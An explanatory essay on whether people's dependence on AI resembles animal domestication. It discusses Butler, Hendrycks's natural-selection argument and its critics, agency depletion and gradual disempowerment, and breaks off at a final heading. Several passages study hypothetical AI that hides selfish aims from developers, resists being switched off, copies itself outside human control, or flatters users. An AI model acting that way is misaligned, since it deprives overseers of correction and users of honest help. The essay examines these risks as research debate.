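# Human dependence on AI and animal domestication: what changes when the dependent species builds and trains its keeper

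## What domestication is and how AI is compared with it

Domestication is a lasting relation in which one species manages another, and the managed species changes over generations to fit. Since 1863 writers have applied the idea to people's dependence on machines, and more recently to their dependence on artificial intelligence (AI). They suggest that people may come to need AI systems roughly as livestock need farmers, and may end up with about as little say in how they live. The comparison has obvious gaps, including that people build AI systems, while livestock did not create farmers. How much the gaps matter depends on what is considered bad about a domesticated animal's position, and this differs a good deal between domesticated animals.

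### Three animals

The silkworm, the caterpillar of the moth *Bombyx mori*, is the extreme case. People have bred it for silk for thousands of years. The adult moth has wings but cannot fly, and the caterpillars barely move in search of food. Growers bring them mulberry leaves, pair the moths, and look after the eggs. Without this care, the species would very likely die out. Growers kill most silkworms with heat as pupae, before they can emerge as moths and break the thread of their cocoons.

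Sheep depend on people less completely. A shepherd finds them pasture, keeps off wolves and decides which rams breed. Many modern breeds no longer shed their fleece, so they suffer if nobody shears them. *Unravelling domestication* (Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of ancient molars from the north-western Mediterranean, which found that sheep had been under stronger selection than goats for 8,000 years, perhaps because people wanted meat, milk and wool from the same animal. Some sheep still live without a shepherd, such as the Soay sheep of St Kilda, a group of islands off Scotland. Biologists call such a population feral, meaning it descends from domesticated animals and now breeds outside human control.

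Cats depend on people even less. They probably began as commensals, animals that live off what people leave lying about and do people little good or harm, according to Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*. People feed house cats, but many abandoned cats can hunt, and feral cats breed without human help. The political scientist James C. Scott would not count cats, dogs or pigs as fully domesticated, because some of them could survive without people.

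A *keeper* provides for another creature and controls the conditions of its life, as a silk grower, a shepherd or a cat's owner does. The *dependent species* is the one that has come to need what the keeper provides.

### What counts as domestication

Scott's rule is one of many definitions of domestication. Spengler and colleagues collected about fifty published definitions, from Francis Galton's in 1865 to those in current dictionaries, and sorted them by nine questions. These include whether the change must be heritable, whether people must benefit, whether one party must control or own the other, and whether only deliberate breeding counts.

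Many biologists consider a population domesticated if people decide which of its members breed. By this definition, farm sheep and silkworms are clearly domesticated, but many cats are not, because they choose their own mates. Other scholars define domestication as a kind of mutualism, a relationship between two species that benefits both. The loosest definition counts any heritable change under human influence, whether or not anyone benefits or is in control.

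Scholars have argued in particular over whether domestication requires control. In 2022 Michael Purugganan proposed limiting the word to mutualisms in which one organism protects, supplies and controls another, and then eats it or takes something from it. The keeper need not be human, since he wanted to include ants that farm fungi or aphids. Charles Clement replied that control is not necessary. Purugganan answered that he meant to define one specific type of mutualism, and that control was part of it. Clement uses a much broader concept, under which people domesticated whole stretches of the Amazon forest by living there and changing the mix of trees. Spengler and colleagues object that this separates domestication from evolution altogether.

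The debate over whether people domesticated species intentionally is older. Darwin thought that people had changed their animals largely by keeping the ones they valued and killing the rest, without intending to alter the breed. Archaeologists in the later twentieth century mostly favoured the view that domestication was a deliberate invention. Spengler and colleagues date the shift back towards Darwin's view to about 2009, and they say that most scholars now take a position between the two and accept that different species were domesticated in different ways. Rye, for instance, seems to have started as a weed in fields of other crops.

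Spengler and colleagues define domestication as any change in a population's heritable traits that results from interactions with humans, whether or not humans control or intend it. This includes rats, garden weeds and the birds at a bird feeder, and Gillis and colleagues add body lice. Spengler and colleagues admit that critics may find the word useless when it is defined this broadly. But they insist that the change must pass to the next generation, so taming a single animal or teaching it a trick is not domestication.

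The comparison with AI depends on what domestication requires. If it doesn't require intention, a machine could be the keeper without intending anything, and so could a plant, as in the argument that wheat domesticated its farmers. If it requires control, anyone who says that machines are domesticating people has to show that machines, or the people who run them, make decisions for others. If it requires heritable change, a few years of chatbot use cannot have domesticated anyone, because a person who learns to rely on a machine has only acquired a habit.

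The worry about dependence concerns an animal's position relative to its keeper, whether or not biologists call the animal domesticated. An elephant caught in the wild and kept on a chain is not domesticated by most definitions, but its keeper still decides whether it eats.

### Butler's machines

The botanist Asa Gray compared machines with evolution in an 1860 passage, which *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of such ideas in the nineteenth century, describes as perhaps the earliest analogy of the kind in print. Samuel Butler, an English writer who farmed sheep in New Zealand in the 1860s, took the analogy further and made people the machines' livestock. He did this in a letter to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, under the name Cellarius.

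Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* treats machinery as a new kingdom of life, which had grown from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. People keep the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to people takes the place that natural selection has among animals. People also keep making machines better able to regulate themselves. Butler reasons that machines must therefore overtake their makers in the long run, and that people will then be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man".

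He then argues that this might be quite comfortable. People generally treat their horses, dogs and cattle kindly, and machines would have a reason to treat people kindly too, because they would need people to feed and repair them and help them reproduce. Machines also couldn't eat people the way people eat sheep. If every other animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be terrible, and machines would be at least as badly off without people.

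There is a hole in this, and Butler half shows it. He writes in a parenthesis that the reproduction of machines will always remain in human hands. A few lines later he allows that machines may in the end come to reproduce by themselves, since people have an interest in bringing this about. If they did, the main reason for kindness would go. (It was never a very strong reason. Silk growers need silkworms too, and what the silkworms get out of it is that growers keep the species going.)

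Butler reworked the letter over several years into "The Machines", the chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872) in which the narrator translates a treatise that persuaded a country to destroy most of its machinery. *The Machines* explains more fully than the letter why people would be unable to give machines up. Steam has allowed the population to grow, so suddenly taking it away would be like doubling the number of people without adding food, rather than a return to their earlier life. The treatise also argues that nobody would resist, because the change would be slow and most people will accept any arrangement that gives them "better food and clothing at a cheaper rate". Machines would rule "with a rod of iron", but people need not worry about their happiness as long as they remained profitable to the machines.

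In the novel, these soothing remarks come from opponents scorned in the treatise. The treatise calls for destroying every mechanical improvement of the last three hundred years, a compromise from the five hundred its writer would have preferred. The only serious reply in the novel is that a machine is a detached limb. On this view, a spade lengthens the forearm, a train is a foot that five hundred people can own together, and man is a "machinate mammal". If that is right, there is no second party that could become a keeper, and the comparison with domestication does not apply.

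By Samuel Butler's own account, the first extended comparison of people with machine-kept animals was a parody of argument by analogy. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory "obviously absurd" and said he had written it to show how a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), which had defended Christianity by arguing from analogy. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He may have played down whatever was serious in them, because he was anxious at the time not to seem to be mocking Darwin.

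### The argument, set out

An analogical argument, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), "cites accepted similarities between two systems" to support the conclusion that a further one exists. The support comes in degrees and never amounts to proof. With Butler's comedy removed and AI systems in place of steam engines, the argument runs:

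1. A domesticated animal's position is precarious because it needs what its keeper provides, it has lost its alternatives, and the keeper decides how to treat it.
2. People are coming to stand in these same relations to AI systems.
3. So the human position is becoming precarious in the same way.

*The three conditions* are need, lost alternatives and the keeper's discretion. A precarious life can still be a good one. A well-loved dog may live better than a wolf, but its good life lasts only as long as its owner has reasons to provide it. In the twentieth century, for example, people kept far fewer working horses once engines took over their jobs.

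One party is at another's mercy only when all three conditions hold. Someone who needs bread and can buy it from ten bakers has little to fear from any one of them. A town with a single water company needs the water and has no other supplier, but it is not at the company's mercy if the law forbids the company to cut anyone off. Of the three animals, the silkworm meets every condition. Many cats have alternatives to their keepers, which is a large part of why the idea of being kept like a cat alarms people less than that of being kept like a silkworm.

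### Whether to argue from analogies at all

Some writers on AI risk think that nobody should argue by analogy. They complain that people treat analogies as evidence when they are only illustrations, and that a vivid analogy gives the impression of a worked-out model of how AI behaves when none exists.

They also think that people choose analogies to fit their conclusions. A speaker who wants to warn about AI may compare it to a chimpanzee raised in a human home, which is charming when small but able to tear off a face when grown. People raise golden retrievers too, and the only obvious reason to choose the chimpanzee is the conclusion it leads to. These critics accept analogies for explaining a new concept or conveying a mental image. They also accept an analogy as one case from a wider class, provided someone has looked for all the relevant cases and not just the frightening ones. For anything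 else, they want direct arguments about how AI systems work, how developers train them and how people use them.

Defenders of analogy reply that the critics use analogies too. One critic describes a future in which AI systems are born into human society and shaped to fill human roles, which sounds a lot like children. An openly stated analogy at least lets others challenge its assumptions. Defenders add that a comparison between AI and an animal or an alien needs to hold only in the respect that the particular argument relies on. They see little sense in asking whether AI is "really" like either, because it will resemble each in some ways and differ in others.

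The critics seem to be right about how analogies are selected, and domestication is a good example because the same animals can be used to support opposite conclusions. If AI is compared to the dog, people are the breeders, with a long record of making animals gentle and useful, but Butler puts people in the dog's place. The biology of dogs doesn't settle which comparison to use.

The criticism leaves room for a more modest use of the comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that analogies can suggest lines of inquiry, whether or not they prove anything. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, adds that when people line up two cases, they tend to notice differences between things that play the same role in both. The comparison with domestication can therefore raise questions about whether people need AI, what alternatives they still have, and who decides how they fare. The answers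 have to come from evidence about people and AI rather than facts about domesticated animals.

### Four differences and a test

A *disanalogy* is a difference between two compared cases that affects whether a conclusion about one applies to the other. Most differences are not disanalogies. For example, AI systems run on silicon and shepherds do not, but it is hard to see why that would make human dependence on AI any safer. This report uses its own test to tell them apart. A difference weakens the comparison if it makes one of the three conditions fail, for example by leaving people an alternative that the animals lack. It makes the human position worse than the animals' if it strengthens a condition. If it does neither, it is irrelevant. The same difference can make a condition fail in some circumstances and strengthen it in others.

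Four differences come up again and again:

- People design and train AI systems, while domesticated animals had no hand in making their keepers.
- People can still switch AI systems off, and no flock can switch off its shepherd.
- People take up AI by decisions of their own, whereas animals never chose domestication.
- AI systems learn from data that people have produced, and no keeper learned how to live from the records of its animals.

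Two of these depend on what training is. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. At the start the numbers are random, and so is the output. Developers then run human text through the model, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the one that actually came next, its error is −log *p*, which is zero at a probability of one, about 0.7 at one half, and about 4.6 at one in a hundred. An algorithm works out which way to adjust each number to make the error slightly smaller, adjusts them all, and repeats this over trillions of words. The trained model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful, so developers train it further. The model produces answers, and human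 raters, another model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check (such as whether a piece of code runs) scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Nobody writes the numbers by hand, and for the most part nobody can tell from them what the model will do. Developers choose the text, the scoring and which of the resulting models to release. They also build new models from earlier ones, or use earlier ones to write and grade the training material. Models therefore come in *lineages*, in which each model is derived from a predecessor or made to replace it.

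## The view that people have domesticated AI

Some philosophers think that people are the keepers and AI systems are the livestock, reversing Butler's comparison of people to horses and dogs. Developers decide which AI systems to build, which to run on thousands of computers and which to withdraw, much as a breeder decides which puppies to keep. The fullest defence of this view began as a reply to a much gloomier argument that AI will evolve out of human control.

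### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American research organisation Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He reasons that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become the dominant force in the development of AI.

He calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps to spread a creature's own information (in an animal, its genes), often at the expense of others, whether or not the creature intends this. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, which spreads his genes. By the same definition, an AI system that takes over a task and puts somebody out of work has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human being.

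To show that natural selection applies to AI at all, Hendrycks relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

1. Members of a population differ from one another.
2. Later members resemble the earlier ones they come from.
3. Some kinds of member leave more successors than others because of how they differ.

None of this requires genes or living things. AI models differ, and each new model in a lineage inherits much of its predecessor's design. Customers and rival developers adopt the successful models and drop the rest.

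Hendrycks worries about which models succeed. He imagines two systems, one easy to switch off and the other so built into a company's work that switching it off would be very inconvenient. The company is more likely to switch off the easy one, so systems that are hard to switch off spread. Similarly, a company that tells its systems never to break the law may lose business to one that tells its systems not to get caught. Managers might all prefer the safer system but feel unable to choose it while their competitors don't.

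Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) makes the fair complaint that the argument is entirely verbal, although evolutionary biology and economics have many formal models that might test it.

### Why meeting the conditions settles little

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows.

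A small example with dogs helps to explain why. Suppose that half the dogs in a village bite people, and that pups take after their parents. If each biter leaves one pup and each of the others leaves three, only a quarter of the next generation will bite. Biologists can write the change in the average of a trait as

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄

where *z* is the trait (1 for a biter, 0 for any other dog), *w* is the number of pups a dog leaves, and w̄ is the average number. In the village the covariance is −0.5 and the average is 2, so the share of biters falls by 0.25. This is a simple form of the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites to show that selection doesn't depend on genetics. The full equation has another term for pups that differ from their parents.

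The equation has no term for why biters leave fewer pups. Perhaps the villagers drown the pups of any dog that bites. If nobody interfered and biters won the fights over food, they might leave three pups each and the others one, and the share of biters would rise to three quarters. Lewontin's conditions hold either way, so they can't be used to predict whether the dogs will become gentler or fiercer.

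Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad meaning, which includes a breeder's choices, to show that AI evolves, but when he predicts that AI will be selfish, he relies on what happened to wild animals, which nobody was breeding.

Boudry and Friederich borrow a finer scale from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In his clearest cases, a population varies a lot, its members copy themselves accurately but not perfectly, and it changes by small steps. Empires are a marginal case because they grow and absorb their neighbours but don't have offspring. Most computer viruses are marginal too, because they spread at different rates but don't mutate. Boudry and Friederich place AI development some way from the clear cases, because engineers often make large changes all at once and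 borrow ideas from rival companies, which tangles the lines of descent.

The most important difference, in their view, is foresight, because engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they try it. But engineers also decide which results to keep, and this matters more, because even if the changes were random, a population would still move in the direction that the people choosing wanted.

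### Who decides what gets copied

Boudry and Friederich apply the biologists' usual test of domestication, control of reproduction, to AI. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a program and keep the best ones, but people start these processes and decide what to do with the results. OpenAI built GPT-5 and chose to release it, rather than GPT-4 making slightly different copies of itself that competed until GPT-5 emerged.

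Selection of this kind can produce the opposite of selfishness. Dog breeders have favoured meekness and obedience in many breeds, and people have usually killed dogs that attacked them, or at least kept those dogs from breeding. Russian geneticists later produced tame foxes by a similar method. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the argument, Boudry (2025) adds that AI companies behave like these breeders. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges a journalist to leave his wife, the company hurries to change the model. Some models have become so cautious that customers complain of boredom.

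One can still describe a dog's genes as selfish, but Boudry and Friederich find this misleading because we know who is choosing the dogs and why. For example, someone could claim that cocker spaniel genes manipulate people into copying them by producing floppy ears.

This seems right about spaniels, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks's example of the two systems. The system that is hard to switch off doesn't have to want anything, and it may be perfectly obedient. The company keeps it because the work would stop without it. Boudry and Friederich reply well to the prediction that competition will breed AI systems that crave power, but they say much less about people coming to need obedient ones.

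### Whether the breeders are free to choose

Hendrycks expected the reply about breeding and answered it in an appendix. He argues that breeders are also under pressure. A company that selects for caution may lose to one that selects for profit, so people mostly select what competition requires. He therefore sees little use in separating natural selection from *artificial selection*, in which a breeder chooses which members of a population reproduce. He also thinks people may lose the chance to choose once they depend on a system, just as nobody could now shut down the internet to design a more secure one.

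Boudry and Friederich answer that fierce competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights and regulators set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected cheap reactors to drive out safe ones.

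Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than either. A reactor can fail in fairly few ways, which engineers understand, but a general AI system can do harm in a great many. Engineers also can't explain how a large model works as well as they can explain a reactor. They reply that breeders were just as ignorant for most of history. Farmers knew nothing about DNA, and new potato varieties were sometimes poisonous, but farmers still chose what to plant.

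The airline example is most reassuring where customers want what is good for them and can tell whether they are getting it. *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good, is much harder to notice than a plane crash, and many people enjoy it. Hendrycks lists both being useful and appearing useful among the traits that help an AI system spread. A product that customers find hard to leave will also tend to do well, whether or not anyone at the company intended to make it hard to leave.

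In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that people may select AI systems for harmful traits. He compares the result to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He says such harm comes from human intentions, such as profit, and has nothing to do with blind evolution. He is probably right about the cause, but it makes little difference to the smoker, and as for dependence, most people are in the smoker's position rather than the tobacco company's.

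### Dangerous breeds and feral machines

Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. An army could select AI weapons for how well they kill, and the weapons would count as domesticated as long as the army decided which ones to build. People have bred dogs for aggression too, and some of these dogs attack their owners.

Breeding can also leave old traits in place. Boudry points out that cattle and pigs still kick and struggle at slaughter after thousands of years under human control. He would like AI developers to build systems with no trace of an instinct for self-preservation. His example is a cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels, which comes to the table and recommends parts of itself to the diners. Developers may have an easier job than farmers, because natural selection had already given the ancestors of cattle a strong wish to live. A new AI model has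 no such ancestors, although it learns from the writing of people, who also evolved a strong wish to live.

A more awkward objection is that an AI system that already had some selfish aims, and understood how its developers chose between models, could hide those aims until the developers could no longer control it. Boudry and Friederich agree that such a system would try to undermine its own domestication, but they say the objection assumes the selfishness it needs to explain. For natural selection to produce this selfishness, models would have to become gradually more selfish and deceptive over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

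That defends their claim about natural selection, but the breeder is still at risk because he can select only on what he sees. If a model acquired hidden aims in some other way, such as through a flaw in its training, its developers might keep copying it because it behaved well. Boudry and Friederich concede that if this led to a catastrophe, it would be little comfort to know that natural selection wasn't to blame.

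Boudry and Friederich's argument holds only while people control how AI systems reproduce. If the systems began to copy themselves without a human deciding it, and to compete for money and computing time, they would be feral, and blind selection could take over. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be gravely dangerous. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn in *Evolvable AI* that AI capable of this kind of evolution may arrive soon, which Boudry disputes. The exchange with Hendrycks made Boudry slightly more worried about AI evolution and made Friederich, who worries more about AI in general, slightly less worried about it.

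Domestication could also end if very capable AI systems planned their own successors. Boudry and Friederich don't expect this to make AI selfish, because the systems would be choosing with foresight. Even if they are right, people would no longer be making the choices, and the claim that people have domesticated AI would be out of date.

### Training as selective breeding

The comparison with breeding also bears on a well-known argument for pessimism about *alignment*, the degree to which an AI system acts as its developers intend. Natural selection shaped people solely to leave descendants, yet people invented contraception. Pessimists argue that if so much selection failed to make people care about leaving descendants, there is little reason to expect training to make AI systems care about their developers' goals.

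Some defenders of training reply that breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, which no one directed. A breeder chooses which animals mate and controls much of the setting in which they live and are tested, and a developer has similar control over a model's training text, practice tasks and scoring. People bred dogs to behave well in particular homes and fields, and it would be odd to call this a failure because dogs don't care about maximising their number of descendants. The sensible test is how dogs treat people, and most treat them rather well.

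Training is also more precise than breeding. A breeder who wants a gentler dog has to wait for a litter and hope that one of the puppies is gentler than its parents. Breeding from that puppy can also pass on its other inherited traits, such as bad hips. A developer doesn't have to wait for a chance variation, because training adjusts all of a model's parameters after each batch of scored answers. Training can also give a model a usable concept of what people want from it, which no breeder could put into a dog's genes.

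On this account, training even has an advantage over raising a child, because a developer decides what the model's rewards will be. Parents can praise kindness, but they can't prevent a child from finding it fun to humiliate someone.

Still, training precisely shapes only the behavior that developers score. If the people rating answers prefer flattery, training will efficiently produce a model that flatters. The effects can also spread in ways developers did not foresee. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in conversations unrelated to code, an effect with no obvious parallel in dog breeding.

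Even perfect success at breeding dogs would not settle what happens if the dogs become much cleverer than people. A superintelligent dog that loved having owners might decide that it could create better owners than people. Defenders of the comparison concede this and suggest that developers improve a model's behaviour and abilities together, stopping often to check the behaviour.

### Domestication as a model to follow

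Domestication can be a recommendation as well as a description of what people have done to AI. Some philosophers want engineers to build moral machines that apply ethical principles in their decisions. A rival proposal is that people should treat AI systems roughly as they treat dogs.

A dog can learn not to bite the postman, but it doesn't understand why biting is wrong and has no part in deciding whether the rule is a good one. People obey moral rules, but they also question them and persuade one another to change them. Defenders of the proposal think that AI systems can't do this, so a "moral machine" would either fall short of morality or be an obedient machine wrongly called moral. They find this less alarming than it sounds, since people have lived alongside animals that can't reflect on rules for thousands of years by breeding suitable animals, training them, and holding owners responsible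 for the damage.

On this view, a person or company should always be liable for what an AI system does, as an owner is for a dog. Where nobody can control a type of system well enough, the law should forbid it, as it forbids keeping some dangerous animals. Rules should also depend on the kind of system, where it is used, and how it relates to the people around it. A robot that looks after someone with dementia calls for more caution than a factory robot, because the patient depends on it and is easier to exploit. In some cases the dependence might be so great that using a machine would be wrong.

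The contrast between people and machines is less obvious now than it was with GPT-3, the 2020 model that defenders of the proposal had in mind. Chatbots can argue at length about whether a rule is fair. This doesn't show that they care about the answer, but the advice about liability is sound whether or not they do.

The dementia patient fits the comparison less easily, because the patient is not the robot's keeper in any useful sense. A nursing home chose the robot, a manufacturer decides what the next version will be like, and the robot brings the patient's meals.

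### Needing what one breeds

Control of reproduction is mainly evidence of who makes the decisions. It is much weaker evidence about need or alternatives. In the 1890s, a cattle disease called rinderpest killed most of the cattle in large parts of East Africa. Maasai herders had decided for generations which bulls would breed, and their cattle had no power over them, but many herders starved because they had too little else to live on.

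Depending on something can also weaken people's control over it. A farmer with fifty cows can get rid of one that kicks, but a family that lives on the milk of a single cow will put up with the kicking, even though it has every right to slaughter her. A hospital that ran all its records and appointments through one AI system might be in a similar position, with managers who had the authority to replace the system but couldn't do without it for the week the change would take.

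Most of the people who need an AI system don't breed it. A fairly small number of employees at a few companies choose which models to train, release and retire. Customers influence these choices through what they buy, and governments can regulate them, but someone who relies on a particular chatbot for work has little say over its successor, much as a person who buys milk has little say over which bull the dairy breeds from next. When the company retires the model, that person has to make do with whatever replaces it.

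## The view that AI is domesticating people

Someone whose work depends on a chatbot that a company may retire is already a little like a domesticated animal. Some writers think nearly everyone could end up in this position. Like Butler, they compare people to domesticated animals, but their argument doesn't require machines to evolve or to want anything.

The three conditions describe the current relationship between two parties, however it arose, so they can apply to people and AI systems even though people build the systems. In much of Europe, ageing farmers used to hand their land to a son or daughter in return for food and a room for life. The parents had raised their own keeper, but this didn't limit the child's choices and was little help if the child turned out to be mean, because by then they could no longer work and had given away the farm. Careful parents got a contract that listed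 the grain and firewood they were owed, which protected them by limiting what the child could decide.

### Obedient machines and fewer choices

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that AI systems could do exactly what people ask and still leave them with little control over their lives. They use "domestication" for a future in which people have given up most of their control over the world in exchange for, at best, having their basic needs met. They consider this an existential risk, meaning one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

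By agency they mean having worthwhile goals to choose from in future, and the means to achieve them. They write a person's agency at time *t* as

F_t = Σ f(g_i,t)

where each *g* is a goal open to the person and *f* is its worth, which depends on how much good it would do and whether the person could achieve it. A choice of ten careers adds little if the person can't afford the training for any of them.

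Adding up the worth of a person's goals can hide losses. Suppose someone has three goals worth 5 each, and an AI system raises one to 20 while wiping out the other two. The total rises from 15 to 20, although the person has only one goal left. When a goal has shrunk, Mitelut and colleagues therefore multiply its worth by a penalty weight. This formula doesn't quite work, because a goal that has vanished is worth zero whatever the weight. Subtracting a penalty for each loss would do what they seem to want.

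In this argument, an intent-aligned system recommends whatever it expects a person to approve of, given the person's goal. People can't judge very complicated plans, so their approval of such plans stops being a guide to what is good for them. Predictable people are also easier to please, so a system that can influence what people want can succeed more often by simplifying their wants, without serving the old ones any better. If narrowing people's tastes happens to win more approval, training will reinforce it, even if nobody intended that.

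People might not notice if AI were domesticating them. Psychologists have found that the feeling of being in control depends heavily on whether events match expectations, and experiments have led people to feel that they caused things they didn't. Mitelut and colleagues also doubt that people's innate need for autonomy would protect them, because even an enslaved person may feel some autonomy in choosing among the few options available.

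In one of the simulations used to illustrate the argument, an imaginary person picks at random among four options. One always pays 1, and the others pay 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time, and 100 a hundredth of the time, so all four are worth the same on average. A simple learning program uses the results to keep a running estimate of each option's value. It should rate them equally, but lucky streaks skew its estimates, and over 10,000 steps it rates the four options best 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively.

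In a further simulation, a person chooses among four options, and the value they place on each drifts at random. The person keeps choosing all four. Mitelut and colleagues then add an adviser that knows the person's values, tells the truth and has no aims of its own. Its advice raises the value the person places on whatever it recommends by 1/200 of the size of the random drift. By the end, the person chooses the same option almost every time.

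Such a small nudge matters because random steps mostly cancel out. Ten thousand random steps of size 1 typically end about 100 from where they started, while 10,000 nudges of 1/200 in the same direction add up to 50. An adviser that knew only the person's original values did less damage, but options still disappeared. Only a fixed limit on how far the adviser could shift any value stopped options from disappearing.

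The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but it is weak evidence about people because the researchers assumed the nudge and left out boredom, friends with different tastes, and rival advisers. The most interesting result is that the person ends up with far more reward than before, because the one surviving option has become so valuable to them. They would presumably rate the adviser as excellent.

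### When nobody needs people's work

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a similar case about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and shop elsewhere, but more because none of these systems can run without people.

Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which has pushed even harsh governments to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A belief survives only if people hold it, so beliefs that ruined every community that adopted them tended to die out.

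AI could weaken all of this by doing people's work better or more cheaply. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them with AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar pressure on governments, which can't remove AI from their armed forces because rivals would outmatch them. People would lose control through a series of small, sensible decisions, without a coup.

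At present employees need an employer, but the employer also needs them, which limits how it can treat them. If AI systems do the work, the employer no longer needs employees, but they still need an income. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would likewise lose much of its reason to keep citizens prosperous, although citizens would need the government more than ever. In both cases the powerful party gains discretion because it loses little by treating people badly. Butler expected machines to be kind to people because the machines would need them, but that reason would also disappear if machines stopped needing people.

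Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have a shrinking share of influence. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art and reach more people than ever, but are marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food or housing, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

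The change might look like good news at first. In one simple model, wages rise during the early stages of automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

### Whether people could prevent it

The argument is a forecast, and most of what it predicts doesn't seem to have happened, since workers' pay has remained a steady share of the economy. Its best present-day evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government relies largely on income such as oil revenue and is often less answerable to its citizens. This evidence is mixed, because Norway has enormous oil wealth and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily, so it doesn't show much about what happens when a government stops needing them.

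Critics of this view say that people could live on shares in AI companies, or on taxes collected from them. Its defenders reply that people would then depend heavily on the state, which enforces property rights and pays out benefits. Someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits can't earn back lost savings, as a worker can. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it solves an economic problem by giving the state more power over people. They also mention the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

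Some critics think that if ownership did keep its value, the main danger would be a small number of very powerful people. This is a good objection to calling AI the keeper, but it is less reassuring for people without shares, who would depend on what the owners' machines provided and might have no other source.

Some people also hope that well-behaved AI would help. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that aligned AI could give people more effective control, and that refusing to hand decisions over to it could be a grave mistake. People could ask their AI systems where a policy would lead before adopting it. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one critic says that corrigible AI, roughly AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, would solve exactly this problem.

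Defenders of this view respond that it matters whom the AI obeys. A tax office's AI could obey the tax office perfectly without giving citizens, or even ministers, much say. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the king, though he no longer decides what the taxes are or how to spend them. Defenders argue that people could likewise go on owning and governing everything mostly in name.

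Critics answer that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. They are right about the history, and it suggests that people would resist too. But it also supports Kulveit and colleagues' main premise, because Charles had to call Parliament in 1640 to raise money for a war. A king with an independent income and an army of machines would not have needed to call it.

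*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them, so sudden dangers such as an AI takeover should come first. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the change weakens people's means of responding, such as votes and strikes, and that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors who don't. Their reply is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't show that a late response would fail, and they don't say when it would be too late. Their proposals include tracking how much of the economy goes to AI and taxing AI revenue to support human work. They expect limits on AI to work mainly as stopgaps, because the more a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it.

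### Dogs, cats and fish

Even if people end up with keepers, some kept lives are much better than others. *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones, 2026), a February lecture at Gresham College in London, compares possible lives with AI to the lives of different pets. Jones's own two dogs have good food, medical care and plenty of affection, and he controls almost everything around them. In a "Dog AI Life", AI orders people's groceries and detects their illnesses before they have symptoms, and they gradually stop providing for themselves.

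A cat gets help too, but it can ignore its owner and leave through the cat flap. A reptile makes choices inside a tank someone else has arranged. A caged bird is safe, but its cage is too small for what the bird can do. A fish stays healthy only while the person running the tank is kind and competent.

These animals differ most in whether they have alternatives. The cat and the dog may eat equally good food, but only the cat can leave when it wants. A person can also live like several of these animals at once. Someone may ignore an app's film recommendations, as a cat would, but be unable to avoid an automated system that decides whether they get a disability benefit.

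Jones worries particularly about technology for old people. Families can buy sensors that track a parent's movements at home, detect falls and call for help. His team at Swansea University worked with older people on a different system, which also monitored the home but gave the data back to the occupants as heatmaps, physical objects and AI-generated stories. The occupants interpreted the data themselves.

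### Whether AI controls human breeding

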